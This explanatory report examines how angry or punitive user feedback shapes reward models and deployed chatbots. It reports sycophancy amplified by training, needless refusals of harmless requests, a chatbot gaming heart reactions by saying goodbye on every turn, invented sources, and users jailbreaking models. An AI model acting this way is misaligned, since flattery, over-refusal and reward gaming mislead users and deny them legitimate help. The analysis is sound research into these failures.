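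*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower definition and found a much lower figure. A language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages, also sampled from WildChat, and labeled 17 percent as negative, 1 percent as positive and 82 percent as expressing no explicit view of the previous answer. Some of the difference from Liu and colleagues' figure may be chance, since they labeled only 34 WildChat conversations by hand, but much of it probably comes from whether an implied complaint counts as negative feedback.

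Open anger is rarer still. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of messages that 372 Google developers sent to the company's coding assistant. Software rated about 7 percent of the roughly 36,000 messages as negative and 1 percent as positive. Only about 0.2 percent were extremely negative, such as one that ordered the assistant to fix something "now!!!!". These professionals were using their employer's software and may have been more restrained than people chatting at home.

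The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only about 200 answers, or 0.6 percent, so those who did may not have been typical. An angry user has more reason to interrupt their work to rate an answer than a mildly disappointed one. If that happens often, thumbs-down ratings will come disproportionately from angry users. Nam and colleagues can't tell whether it does, because only 32 messages had both a button rating and a clearly positive or negative tone. In those, the rating and the tone agreed more often than chance would predict.

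The shortage of praise resembles a result from Makovi and colleagues' experiment, in which people rewarded supposed machines less often than supposed humans, but the chat logs contain no human assistants for comparison. Nam and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a complaint can get the user a better answer while praise usually gets them nothing.

Conversations with a negative tone averaged about 10 messages, compared with about 4 for neutral ones. Users may have been losing patience with repeated failures, as some of the people training virtual dogs seem to have done. Longer conversations also give people more chances to complain. Developers whose messages were more negative were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the following weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15. Some unhappy users may stop using the assistant instead of punishing it, which also ends their feedback.

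### What makes people swear at a chatbot?

In November 2026, news outlets reported that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted one, citing a report by the analytics company Searchable. According to 24 Канал's *Огромное количество людей оскорбляет ИИ*, a Ukrainian news story, Searchable analyzed 8 million messages that people had voluntarily shared from their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the report's figures as 33 percent of users and 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000.

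These figures measure different things. A third of users might each have sworn only once in a year of otherwise polite conversation. A count of derogatory words is low partly because most words in any message have nothing to do with the chatbot. People who agree to share their conversations may also behave differently from those who don't.

葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, a Taiwanese news story, that 52 percent of the hostile messages followed a failure in which the chatbot ignored instructions, gave a wrong or made-up answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8 percent came after it refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. The remaining 40 percent had other causes, some of which may have been moral lapses.

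Made-up answers are hard to classify. A chatbot that invents a source has failed to give a correct answer, but many people would also say it lied, because it presented the source as real. A user who swears at it may be angry about the dishonesty or the wasted time, and Searchable's category doesn't separate the two.

Swearing didn't seem to help. In a passage of the report that 24 Канал quotes, users had settled 31 percent of profane complaints by the end of the conversation, compared with 41 percent of calm corrections. The errors behind the complaints stayed unfixed in 35 percent of the profane cases and 24 percent of the calm ones. The Taiwanese story gives 24 and 35 percent as the shares that were resolved, apparently confusing them with the shares that weren't. Neither version shows that rudeness makes a chatbot perform worse. People may swear more at problems the chatbot can't solve,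 and a calm correction may be more useful because it says what went wrong.

Since November 12, Anthropic has restricted some of this behavior with a rule against sustained and needless cruelty toward its models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude* (2026) notes that ordinary frustration and criticism remain acceptable, so users can presumably still give an angry thumbs-down.

### Marking a model down for refusing

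Users sometimes give a model negative feedback for behaving correctly. Peng and colleagues were building a reward model from WildChat, and when they checked a sample of the messages by hand, they found users complaining after a model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Each complaint would have become a low score for an answer that deserved a high one.

They used a language model to search the negative feedback for complaints of this kind. It found about 572, very few compared with the 186,000 labeled answers in the finished dataset. Yet the smaller of their two reward models chose the justified refusal in 90.4 percent of test cases with the corrections and in only 28.5 percent without them.

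Peng and colleagues write that users often react negatively to correct refusals, but they don't report how many correct refusals drew no complaint. If there were 1,000 correct refusals in total, more than half drew a complaint, and if there were 20,000, fewer than 3 percent did. The count of complaints also depends on a language model's judgment of which refusals were correct.

Liu and colleagues found no sign that refusals draw more negative feedback than other answers. They compared samples of 1,000 answers that had drawn negative feedback, positive feedback or neither in particular. Refusals made up about 2.5 percent of the answers in LMSYS and under 1 percent in WildChat, and the samples did not differ meaningfully. They conclude that users mostly complain about unsatisfactory answers.

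This comparison could have missed a moderate effect. At a rate of 2.5 percent, a sample of 1,000 contains about 25 refusals, and a sample with 35 would not clearly differ by more than chance. Liu and colleagues also used a language model to find the feedback. On conversations they had labeled themselves, only 61 percent of the messages the model flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36 percent of all the messages that did. Such errors make differences between the samples harder to detect.

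Refusals may play a larger part in hostility than in ordinary complaints. In Searchable's data, refusals and lectures together caused 8 percent of hostile messages. If refusals made up only 2.5 percent of answers there, as in the older LMSYS logs, their share of hostile messages would be about three times their share of answers. That is a rough guess, because the models and users were different and the 8 percent includes lectures. But it would make sense if a refusal that sounds like an accusation angers people more than a wrong answer does.

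Users sometimes praise a model for behaving badly. In both collections, the prompts that led to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. Liu and colleagues read through examples and found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Some LMSYS users were trying to *jailbreak* the model, or get it to ignore its safety training, and encouraged it to go further with a harmful task. Training on their feedback as it stands would reward the model for complying.

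A complaint about a refusal can also be fair. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026), a blog post critical of Google, reports that an update in August 2026 made the Gemini app refuse harmless creative writing and even a question about converting a document to Markdown. It also reports that the app's Google Play rating then fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The timing alone doesn't prove that the refusals caused the drop. If they did, many of those low ratings were reasonable by the corrective standard, since the app needed to refuse less.

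A user may be just as angry about a right refusal as a wrong one. The developer has to judge the request before deciding what the rating means, and can't do that if the thumbs-down was stored without the conversation.

### When a chatbot disagrees

A chatbot can also displease people by disagreeing with them. *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), a University of Michigan article in Gadget, describes a study in which Atakan Atamer and colleagues gave each of 482 American adults one of three imagined dilemmas. The dilemmas concerned forgiving a partner who had cheated, a conflict between a partner and family, and telling a group of friends that you want something different from them. None had an objectively right answer.

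Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI response that either supported or challenged their reasoning. Those the AI supported became more confident, but those it challenged did not become significantly less confident. The challenged participants saw the AI as more machine-like and less able to understand emotions, and they were less interested in using it again for such conversations.

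The AI had done nothing wrong, so this is not punishment for a moral lapse. Declining to use a chatbot again is more like avoiding a friend who gives unwelcome advice, and the user gives up little by doing it. The groups might also differ because the people the AI agreed with came to like it more, while the others' opinion of it barely changed. A third group that read a neutral response would help to separate these two explanations.

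The study measured attitudes rather than ratings. People would probably give lower scores to a chatbot they see as less understanding, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that people prefer answers that match the user's views. But some people may dislike being challenged and still rate the challenge as useful. If most people rate it lower instead, training on user ratings would reward a model for agreeing with people who are wrong. Harsh ratings for honest disagreement could then lead the model to flatter people about bad decisions, which is also a moral lapse because it can do harm.

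The result is also relevant to how people will react to a model that admits a mistake or corrects a user. In the dilemmas, people could dismiss the AI's view because nobody could prove them wrong. But a chatbot that points out an error in a tax return can show its evidence, and its user could save money by listening. People may punish a model less for disagreeing in such cases.

### Do complaints make good lessons?

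If users' complaints are mostly accurate reports of failure, training on them should improve a model. Liu and colleagues tested this on two small models, Vicuna and Mistral. They first trained the models toward answers that users had praised and away from answers that users had complained about, using KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

The results were mixed. With feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna's score stayed at 6.09 out of 10 on a test of short questions and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a set of harder tasks. Mistral's score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 on the short questions but barely improved on the harder tasks. With feedback from WildChat, Mistral improved considerably on both tests, while Vicuna got slightly worse on the harder one.

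A verdict leaves out what the user wanted, so Liu and colleagues also tried to use the content of the complaint. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that had drawn negative feedback, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone. They then trained the small models to imitate the rewritten answers. With WildChat data, Vicuna scored 6.86 on the short questions when the rewriter had seen the complaints and 6.38 when it hadn't. On the harder tasks, Vicuna did worse with the complaints, scoring 23.4 compared with 28.0 without them.

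Liu and colleagues suggest that the harder tasks come with clear and detailed instructions. A complaint in a chat often supplies a detail the user left out of the request, so training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which may make it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, a student who receives three pages and says "make it shorter" may never have asked for one page. A model that learns from this to write short answers will disappoint the next student who wants three pages.

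So negative feedback can be poor training data even when nobody is angry. Punitive bias would make this worse, but the mixed results aren't evidence of it, because vague requests and errors in the software that detected the feedback could explain them. Training separate models on angry and calm complaints about equally bad answers would show whether anger makes the feedback worse for training.

### Failures outnumber lapses

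Users complain mostly when a model fails to do what they asked. Such failures account for just over half of the hostile messages in Searchable's data, and Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about negative feedback in general. Refusals provoke a smaller share, and people at least like a chatbot less when it disagrees with them. None of these researchers counted moral lapses separately, so their data don't show how harshly users respond when they notice one.

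Users could be harsh on moral lapses even if few of their complaints concern them, because lapses may be rare. Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 ordinary failures and 10 moral lapses. If users complain about 20 percent of the failures and 80 percent of the lapses, the developer receives 200 complaints about failures and 8 about lapses. About 4 percent of the complaints then concern lapses, even though users are four times as likely to complain about a lapse as about an ordinary failure. To measure harshness, researchers need to count the lapses that drew no complaint as well as those that did.

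That count is difficult because users can overlook a lapse. They notice a broken program as soon as they run it, but they may never learn that a chatbot invented a source or would have given different hiring advice if the candidate had another name. A student who doesn't look up the invented source may give the answer a thumbs-up.

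## How does a harsh rating change the reward model and the trained model?

A harsh rating affects the reward model, which in turn affects the policy. Both steps depend on how the answers to a prompt compare with one another, so the effect of harshness depends mainly on which answers raters score harshly. Most of the figures below come from the formulas rather than from experiments.

### A dislike of all AI answers

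If some raters take 3 points off every answer because they dislike AI, the difference between any two answers' scores stays the same. The raters still choose the same answers, so their dislike doesn't affect the preference data.

The trained model would be the same even if the deduction did get into the reward model's scores. The policy that best meets the training goal is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

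where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference policy, and training multiplies this by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Taking 3 points off every score multiplies the top of the fraction by $e^{-3/\beta}$. It does the same to $Z(x)$, so the two changes cancel. The model has to give some answer, and it can't avoid a deduction that applies to all of them.

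In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that deducting the same amount from the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the comparisons between those answers nor the best policy. The deduction can vary from prompt to prompt, so raters could be harsher on all AI answers about medicine than on all AI answers about cooking without changing either. Their method, DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

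*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern in automated evaluators (reward models and language models that grade answers). The scores they gave to single answers shifted substantially with the language, but they picked the better of two answers almost as reliably in one language as in another. No evaluator's accuracy on chat or safety questions differed by more than 7 percentage points between English and Russian. These differences could mean that language did not shift both answers' scores equally, or that some evaluators were worse at Russian.

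Human raters also differ in how generous they are. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), workers scored single answers from 1 to 5. A model given the text, the workers' mouse movements and their gaze explained only about 5 percent of the variation in scores, possibly because each worker leaned toward high or low scores. Comparing answers removes this leaning but can introduce a different bias. When the workers had to compare each answer with the previous one, they preferred the current answer 70 percent of the time.

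### Where a uniform penalty still matters

The deduction cancels only if it applies to both answers. Suppose a developer pairs AI answers with answers written by people, and raters who can tell them apart take 1 point off the AI's. An AI answer as good as the human one then wins only 27 percent of the time. If the reward model receives only the text, it can fit these results only by giving lower scores to features common in AI writing, such as stock phrases. Training would then teach the policy to avoid those features, including harmless ones.

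A uniform penalty can also have uneven effects when there is a fixed cut-off. Suppose a developer trains only on answers that scored at least 5 out of 7, and that good answers to easy questions deserve a 6 or 7 while good answers to hard questions deserve a 5. If raters take 1 point off every answer, the good answers to hard questions fall to 4 and drop out of the training data, while those to easy questions stay in.

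Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also involve a cut-off, because each user decides how good an answer must be to deserve a thumbs-up. This matters for KTO, the method Liu and colleagues tried on users' praise and complaints. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each desirable and undesirable example counts.

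It follows from their formula that if a share $q$ of users gives an answer a thumbs-up, the push on that answer's probability has the same sign as

$$q\lambda_D - (1-q)\lambda_U.$$

If KTO weights approval and disapproval equally, it makes an answer more likely when more than half of users approve of it. Suppose 80 percent approve of one answer to a prompt and 60 percent approve of another. KTO makes both more likely. If a general dislike of AI then lowers each figure by 40 points, to 40 and 20 percent, KTO makes both less likely. The probabilities of all answers must add up to 1, so answers that nobody has rated become more likely. Users still prefer the first answer to the second, so asking them to compare the two would have given the same result with or without the dislike.

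The weights can undo much of this. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting them so that the number of desirable examples times $\lambda_D$ is 1 to 1.5 times the number of undesirable examples times $\lambda_U$. At a ratio of 1, the dividing line is the average approval rate. If both answers get the same number of verdicts, that rate is 70 percent without the dislike and 30 percent with it. In both cases, the better answer is above the line and the worse one is below it.

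Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested KTO on very unbalanced data. They discarded up to 90 percent of the desirable examples, adjusted the weights, and still got a better model than DPO produced. This is limited evidence about harsh users, because the researchers discarded good examples at random, whereas a harsh user labels good examples as bad.

Other methods for single verdicts make similar adjustments. *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) puts the dividing line halfway between the average scores of thumbs-up and thumbs-down answers, where an answer's score measures how much training has raised its probability. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) normalizes the rewards users gave. Such adjustments may offset some of the harshness applied to all answers, but they don't distinguish a fair deduction for a lapse from an excessive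 one.

### When 30 percent of the ratings are punitive

Harshness specifically toward lapses does not cancel out. In the tax question, one answer is helpful but includes a small lie, and the other is a polite refusal. If the helpful answer deserves to win by 0.5 points under the chosen standard, about 62 percent of fair raters choose it.

Now suppose that 30 percent of the ratings come from punitive raters, who take a further 2.5 points off for the lie. For them, the helpful answer loses by 2 points, and they choose it only 12 percent of the time. Its share of all the votes is

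$$0.7 \times 0.622 + 0.3 \times 0.119 \approx 0.471.$$

The best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 0.471/0.529, or about -0.12. The reward model now scores the refusal slightly higher, although 70 percent of the ratings were fair.

Suppose the starting model gives each answer half the time, and the KL coefficient $\beta$ is 0.1, the default Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for a similar setting in KTO. With only fair raters, training multiplies the odds of the helpful answer by $e^{0.5/0.1}$, or about 148, and the trained model gives it 99 percent of the time. The punitive ratings change the vote by 15 percentage points, which lowers the multiplier to about 0.32. The trained model then gives the helpful answer 24 percent of the time, a drop of 75 points.

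| Punitive ratings | Votes for the helpful answer | Fitted gap | Helpful answer's share after training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 62% | 0.50 | 99% |
| 10% | 57% | 0.29 | 95% |
| 20% | 52% | 0.09 | 71% |
| 30% | 47% | -0.11 | 24% |
| 40% | 42% | -0.32 | 4% |

The preference reverses when about 24 percent of the ratings are punitive. This threshold is lower when the two answers deserve closer ratings, so punitive bias is most likely to reverse close calls. If the helpful answer had deserved to win by 2 points, and 30 percent of raters had still taken off the extra 2.5, it would have received 73 percent of the votes and made up more than 99.9 percent of the trained model's answers.

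All the inputs are illustrative, and no known study shows what share of ratings is punitive. The calculation also assumes that the reward model fits the vote on this pair exactly. A real reward model has to fit many pairs at once, and its scores can differ from the raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that models of human preference disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of evaluations on pairs of answers designed to isolate one feature at a time. A reward model trained on punitive ratings might therefore penalize lapses more than the raters did, penalize them less, or penalize something else that tends to accompany lapses.

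In theory, DPO leads to the same best policy as RLHF, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this equivalence depends on an implicit assumption and can fail.

The trained model's preference also depends on the starting model. In the example, the punitive ratings multiply the odds of the refusal by about 3.1. If the starting model gave the helpful answer 10 times as often as the refusal, the trained model would still give it about 3 times as often. Ethayarajh and colleagues regard this as a weakness of DPO, because the trained model can still favor an answer that most raters reject. They proved that KTO with equal weights moves the model toward the majority's choice whatever the starting odds. That is an advantage if the majority is right, but in this example the 53 percent majority for the refusal exists only because of the punitive raters.

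### More raters, same bias

Suppose the 30 percent had been careless instead of punitive and had chosen by coin toss. The helpful answer would get 59 percent of the votes, the fitted gap would be 0.35, and the helpful answer's share after training would be 97 percent. Coin tosses pull the vote toward an even split but can't reverse the majority. Even if 90 percent of the ratings were coin tosses, the helpful answer would still narrowly win the vote and have a 62 percent share after training.

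Hiring more raters solves the problem of random ratings, because chance errors in opposite directions increasingly cancel out. But it makes the problem of punitive ratings worse, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of a preference that is wrong by the chosen standard. If 30 percent of ratings are punitive on average, the helpful answer still wins the vote by luck about a quarter of the time with 100 ratings, but almost never with 10,000.

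Even a small shared bias can have a large effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that the 3-point shift in their example of strained raters changes the fitted gap by about 0.12. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 and equal starting odds, that change in the gap would raise the favored answer's share from 50 to 77 percent.

KTO has some protection against mistaken ratings. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that an example loses its influence on training as the model's implied score for the answer becomes extreme in either direction. If the model strongly favors an answer, an occasional thumbs-down on it has little effect. This limits the harm from a mistaken or angry thumbs-down, but it also weakens fair complaints about bad answers that the model strongly favors.

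### What a comparison records about anger

A comparison doesn't show how strongly a rater felt, so a harsher penalty changes the data only if it makes more raters switch to the other answer.

In the tax example, the punitive raters scored the helpful answer 2 points below the refusal. If they were furious and scored it 6 points below, they would choose it 0.2 percent of the time instead of 12 percent. The helpful answer's share of all the votes would fall from 47 to 44 percent, and its share after training would fall from 24 to 7 percent. Any further anger would change almost nothing, because these raters would already almost never choose the helpful answer.

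Scores have no such limit except the ends of the scale. If a developer averaged the raters' scores, the helpful answer would trail by 0.25 points in the first case and by 1.45 in the second. Comparisons therefore protect better against a small group of extremely angry raters but less well against a large group of mildly punitive ones.

Comparisons can also rank lapses in the wrong order. Suppose a different lapse bothers everyone a little, so that every rater scores the answer 0.3 points below the refusal. About 43 percent would choose that answer over the refusal, slightly fewer than the 44 percent who choose the answer that made 30 percent of raters furious, so the reward model would give the mild lapse the lower score. If 97 percent of raters reject an answer with an invented source, and 97 percent reject one that recommends a fatal dose of medicine, the reward model would score both answers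 equally far below the refusal.

### The effect of the KL coefficient

The next table shows how often the trained model gives the helpful answer at different values of the KL coefficient, starting from equal odds.

| KL coefficient | Fair ratings only | 30% coin tosses | 30% punitive ratings |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62% | 59% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 97% | 24% |
| 0.05 | more than 99.9% | 99.9% | 9% |

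With a coefficient of 1, the model gives each answer in proportion to its votes. Lower coefficients exaggerate the majority's preference, whether or not it is right. A developer who raised the coefficient to limit the effect of punitive ratings would also lose much of the benefit of fair ones.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains that developers often adjust the coefficient during training to keep the divergence from the starting model near a target. Suppose the target were 0.14 and applied only to the tax question. Training would then move the helpful answer's share to 76 percent if its fitted gap was positive and to 24 percent if it was negative, regardless of the size of the gap. Coin-toss ratings would therefore do no harm, and punitive ratings would do harm only if they reversed the preference. A real target covers all the prompts together, so the prompts with the largest gaps account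 for most of the divergence.

### How training amplifies a type of answer

A real model chooses among an enormous number of possible answers, so it helps to know what happens to a whole type of answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the ideal policy, they proved that

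$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The left side is the change in how often the model agrees with the false belief. On the right, the covariance is positive if agreement tends to go with a high value of $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's own answers. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance decides whether training makes the model more sycophantic. (Shapira and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse of the KL coefficient. The formula here keeps the earlier meaning.)

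When training changes the model only slightly, sycophancy increases if answers that agree with a false belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agrees with false beliefs. If it almost never does, there is little sycophancy to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues then traced the difference in average scores back to how raters judge mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Each pair has a log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' preferences, the average log-odds across these pairs equals the difference in average scores. If the model doesn't fit, the average log-odds guarantees a higher score for agreement only when it exceeds an allowance for the error.

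An answer type can win most of its comparisons and still get the lower average score. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat the corrections 60 percent of the time, and the remaining one in ten win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing answers win 54 percent of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 points lower because those few answers score so far below the corrections. A developer who looked only at win rates would predict the wrong change in the trained model.

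Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreement by taking factual questions and adding a hint that the user held a mistaken view. In one question, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and tentatively suggests that it can. In other versions, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were factually accurate, and three public reward models scored them.

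The supportive answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence that a tilt in the reward model predicts a change in behavior, at least when the reward model's scores are used to choose among finished answers. It is weaker evidence about what caused the tilt. The supportive and factual answers came from different instructions, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have scored the supportive ones higher for their encouraging style. They also didn't vary the human raters' bias, so the link from biased ratings to a tilted reward model is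 derived but untested.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting model's agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over its correcting answers. The smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\ \beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

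Among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this penalty produces the one closest to the policy ordinary training would have produced. The penalty is zero where training would not have increased sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The method needs a detector for agreement with a false belief. The policy may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by supporting the belief through selective framing instead of saying that the user is right.

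### Caution in place of agreement

Shapira and colleagues proved the covariance rule for any behavior that an answer either shows or doesn't, so it can also be applied to caution, although they did not consider this case. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer refuses or waters down a request that the model should fulfill, and 0 if it helps. Training then increases over-refusal if cautious answers have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$ than helpful ones. When training changes the model only slightly, comparing the two groups' average scores is enough.

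Punitive bias favors cautious answers if they contain fewer lapses. Suppose the reward model deducts 2 points too many for each lapse, and 20 percent of helpful answers but only 2 percent of cautious answers contain one. The bias lowers the average score of helpful answers by 0.40 points and that of cautious answers by 0.04, a difference of 0.36. If helpful answers should lead by 0.5, they still lead by 0.14, and gentle training makes the model more helpful, though by less than it should. If they should lead by only 0.3, they trail by 0.06, and over-refusal increases. The risk is therefore greatest on topics where the model's helpful answers often contain lapses.

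Some answers may also help without a lapse. Suppose that in the tax example, 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers is helpful and honest, and the reward model scores such answers 1 point above the refusal. The rest are split evenly between refusals and helpful answers that contain the lie. Training with a KL coefficient of 1 raises refusals from 50 to 53 percent of answers and leaves helpful, honest answers below 1 percent. With a coefficient of 0.1, helpful, honest answers rise to 97 percent and refusals fall to 2 percent.

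The same harsh ratings that cause over-refusal under weaker training can thus usefully correct the model under stronger training. Shapira and colleagues give a general example of such a reversal, in which a few answers with very high scores outweigh a difference in average scores. The calculation assumes that training finds the rare honest answer, but training can reward that answer only after the model produces it. A model that doesn't know the honest answer can't learn it this way.

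Their correction would also work on caution, but it would not undo the punitive bias. In the original example with two answers, the smallest penalty on the refusal that makes the scores equal is 0.11 points, which returns the helpful answer's share from 24 percent to the starting 50 percent. If all the ratings had been fair, the share would have been 99 percent. Reaching that share would take a penalty of about 0.61 points, and the developer would have to know what fair raters would have chosen to calculate it.

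*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on how reward models score cautious answers. In the study, 480 people in the US judged answers to requests that could be innocent or malicious, such as a request for classic jokes from someone who might want to offend people. Each participant read a motive for the request and then saw one of five kinds of answer, from a flat refusal to full help. Apart from full help, people reacted best to *partial compliance*, which gives general information without usable details. They reacted less than half as negatively to it as to a flat refusal.

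The researchers then had five reward models and the language model GPT-4o score the same kinds of answer. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the cautious answers. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several of the models scored a flat refusal highest. A language model trained on such scores would learn to refuse flatly where vaguer help might have been safe and more welcome.

However, the results don't show that the reward models favor caution in general. When the motive was innocent, they mostly favored full or partial help on the ordinary-looking requests. On a second set of requests that looked harmful, two of them ranked full help first whatever the motive. People's reactions are also a doubtful standard, because participants preferred full help even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. And Zheng and colleagues didn't examine the ratings used to train the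 reward models, so a preference for flat refusals could come from the developers' safety rules rather than from punitive raters.

Developers can add training examples that discourage over-refusal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that several models released in 2023 refused innocent requests because of a single word, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Linux process, and that such refusals have since become less prominent. For the open model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the developers paired safe, helpful answers to harmless prompts with needless refusals, and labeled the refusals as the worse answers. In the terms of the covariance rule, these are mixed pairs in which caution always loses. But the helpful answers had passed a safety filter, so the reward model learns from these pairs to score safe help above a refusal, not how to score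 help that comes with a small lapse.

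## What happens when a deployed model keeps learning from angry users?

A company that retrains its chatbot on user feedback creates a loop. Suppose the chatbot invents a source for a student's essay. Some students notice and complain, press thumbs-down or stop using the chatbot, while others never find out. The company records some of these reactions, trains a new version on them and releases it. Students then react to the new version, and their reactions feed the next round of training.

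| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Users react to a lapse | Measured for failures in general, rarely for moral lapses |
| The system records some reactions and misses others | Measured |
| Training on the recorded reactions changes the model | Measured for praise, derived for punitive ratings |
| Users react to the changed model | Measured for praise, conjectured for anger |

The clearest measurement of a full cycle of this loop concerns praise. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which answers users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, changing only the weight given to this prediction. In a live test, the version with the most weight got 28 percent more hearts than the version with none. Because users tend to put hearts on friendly goodbyes, it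 also used the word "bye" in 2.8 percent of its answers, up from 0.7 percent, and in the worst cases said goodbye on every turn.

Users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages, so most satisfied users leave no record. Some answers are also more likely than others to get any reaction, a problem that *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) calls selection bias. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are happy with an answer and 100 are angry about it. If 1 percent of the happy users and 10 percent of the angry ones press a button, the company receives 9 thumbs-up and 10 thumbs-down, so most of the recorded feedback is negative even though 90 percent of users were happy.

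### When does the loop settle down?

Users complain about lapses and also about needless refusals. As a model becomes more cautious, it commits fewer lapses and refuses more, so at some level of caution the two kinds of complaint balance. Let $d_t$ be the distance between version $t$ and this balance point, and suppose each retraining corrects a multiple $k$ of that distance:

$$d_{t+1} = d_t - k\,d_t = (1-k)\,d_t.$$

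If the model starts 8 units too careless and $k$ is 0.5, the distance shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If $k$ is 1.5, the next version is 4 units too cautious and the one after that is 2 units too careless, but the model still settles. If $k$ is 2.5, each correction overshoots so far that the distance grows to 12, then 18, then 27. Harsh ratings can raise $k$ by making each correction larger.

Delay makes the loop less stable. If each version learns from the ratings of the version before last, the loop diverges once $k$ exceeds 1 instead of 2. Users' anger about a lapse may then keep changing the model after the lapse has stopped.

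A stable feedback loop can also settle on the wrong behavior. If users punish lapses more than the corrective standard warrants but judge refusals fairly, complaints about the two balance only when the model is too cautious, and further rounds of the same feedback would keep it that way.

This model is deliberately simple, but a real product has shown both a recovery and an overshoot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The false refusal rate fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent on conversations from users. On internal test conversations, it rose above 30 percent in the fifth and sixth versions, then fell to about 20 percent.

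Nie and colleagues present this as evidence that repeated retraining can correct overcautious safety tuning. However, the company had a direct measure of the problem because the researchers consistently asked trained annotators whether a response was a false refusal, instead of relying on users' reactions. A company with only thumbs-down ratings would have had to work out which were complaints about refusals, and which of those refusals were wrong.

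The feedback loop went wrong with the twelfth version. On user conversations, the reward model scored it above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. On internal conversations, it did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the live test, the measure of how deeply users engaged was 2.9 percent lower. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on a reward model that was unreliable for answers of this kind, and they now aim to keep the win rate it gives new versions below 65 percent.

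The results also show how quickly feedback goes out of date, so fresh ratings matter even if the old ones were fair. A reward model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 picked the preferred response in 62 percent of comparisons from a late December batch. A version also trained on the December data did so in 74 percent.

### Users who leave without rating

Some users express their anger by leaving. Han and colleagues compared new users' first-day ratings with whether they were still active in the second week. Users whose share of thumbs-down ratings was 10 percentage points higher had 7 percent lower odds of staying. If 50 percent of users with the lower share stayed, about 48 percent of those with the higher share would stay. The difference is small and only a correlation, but it could add up over many updates.

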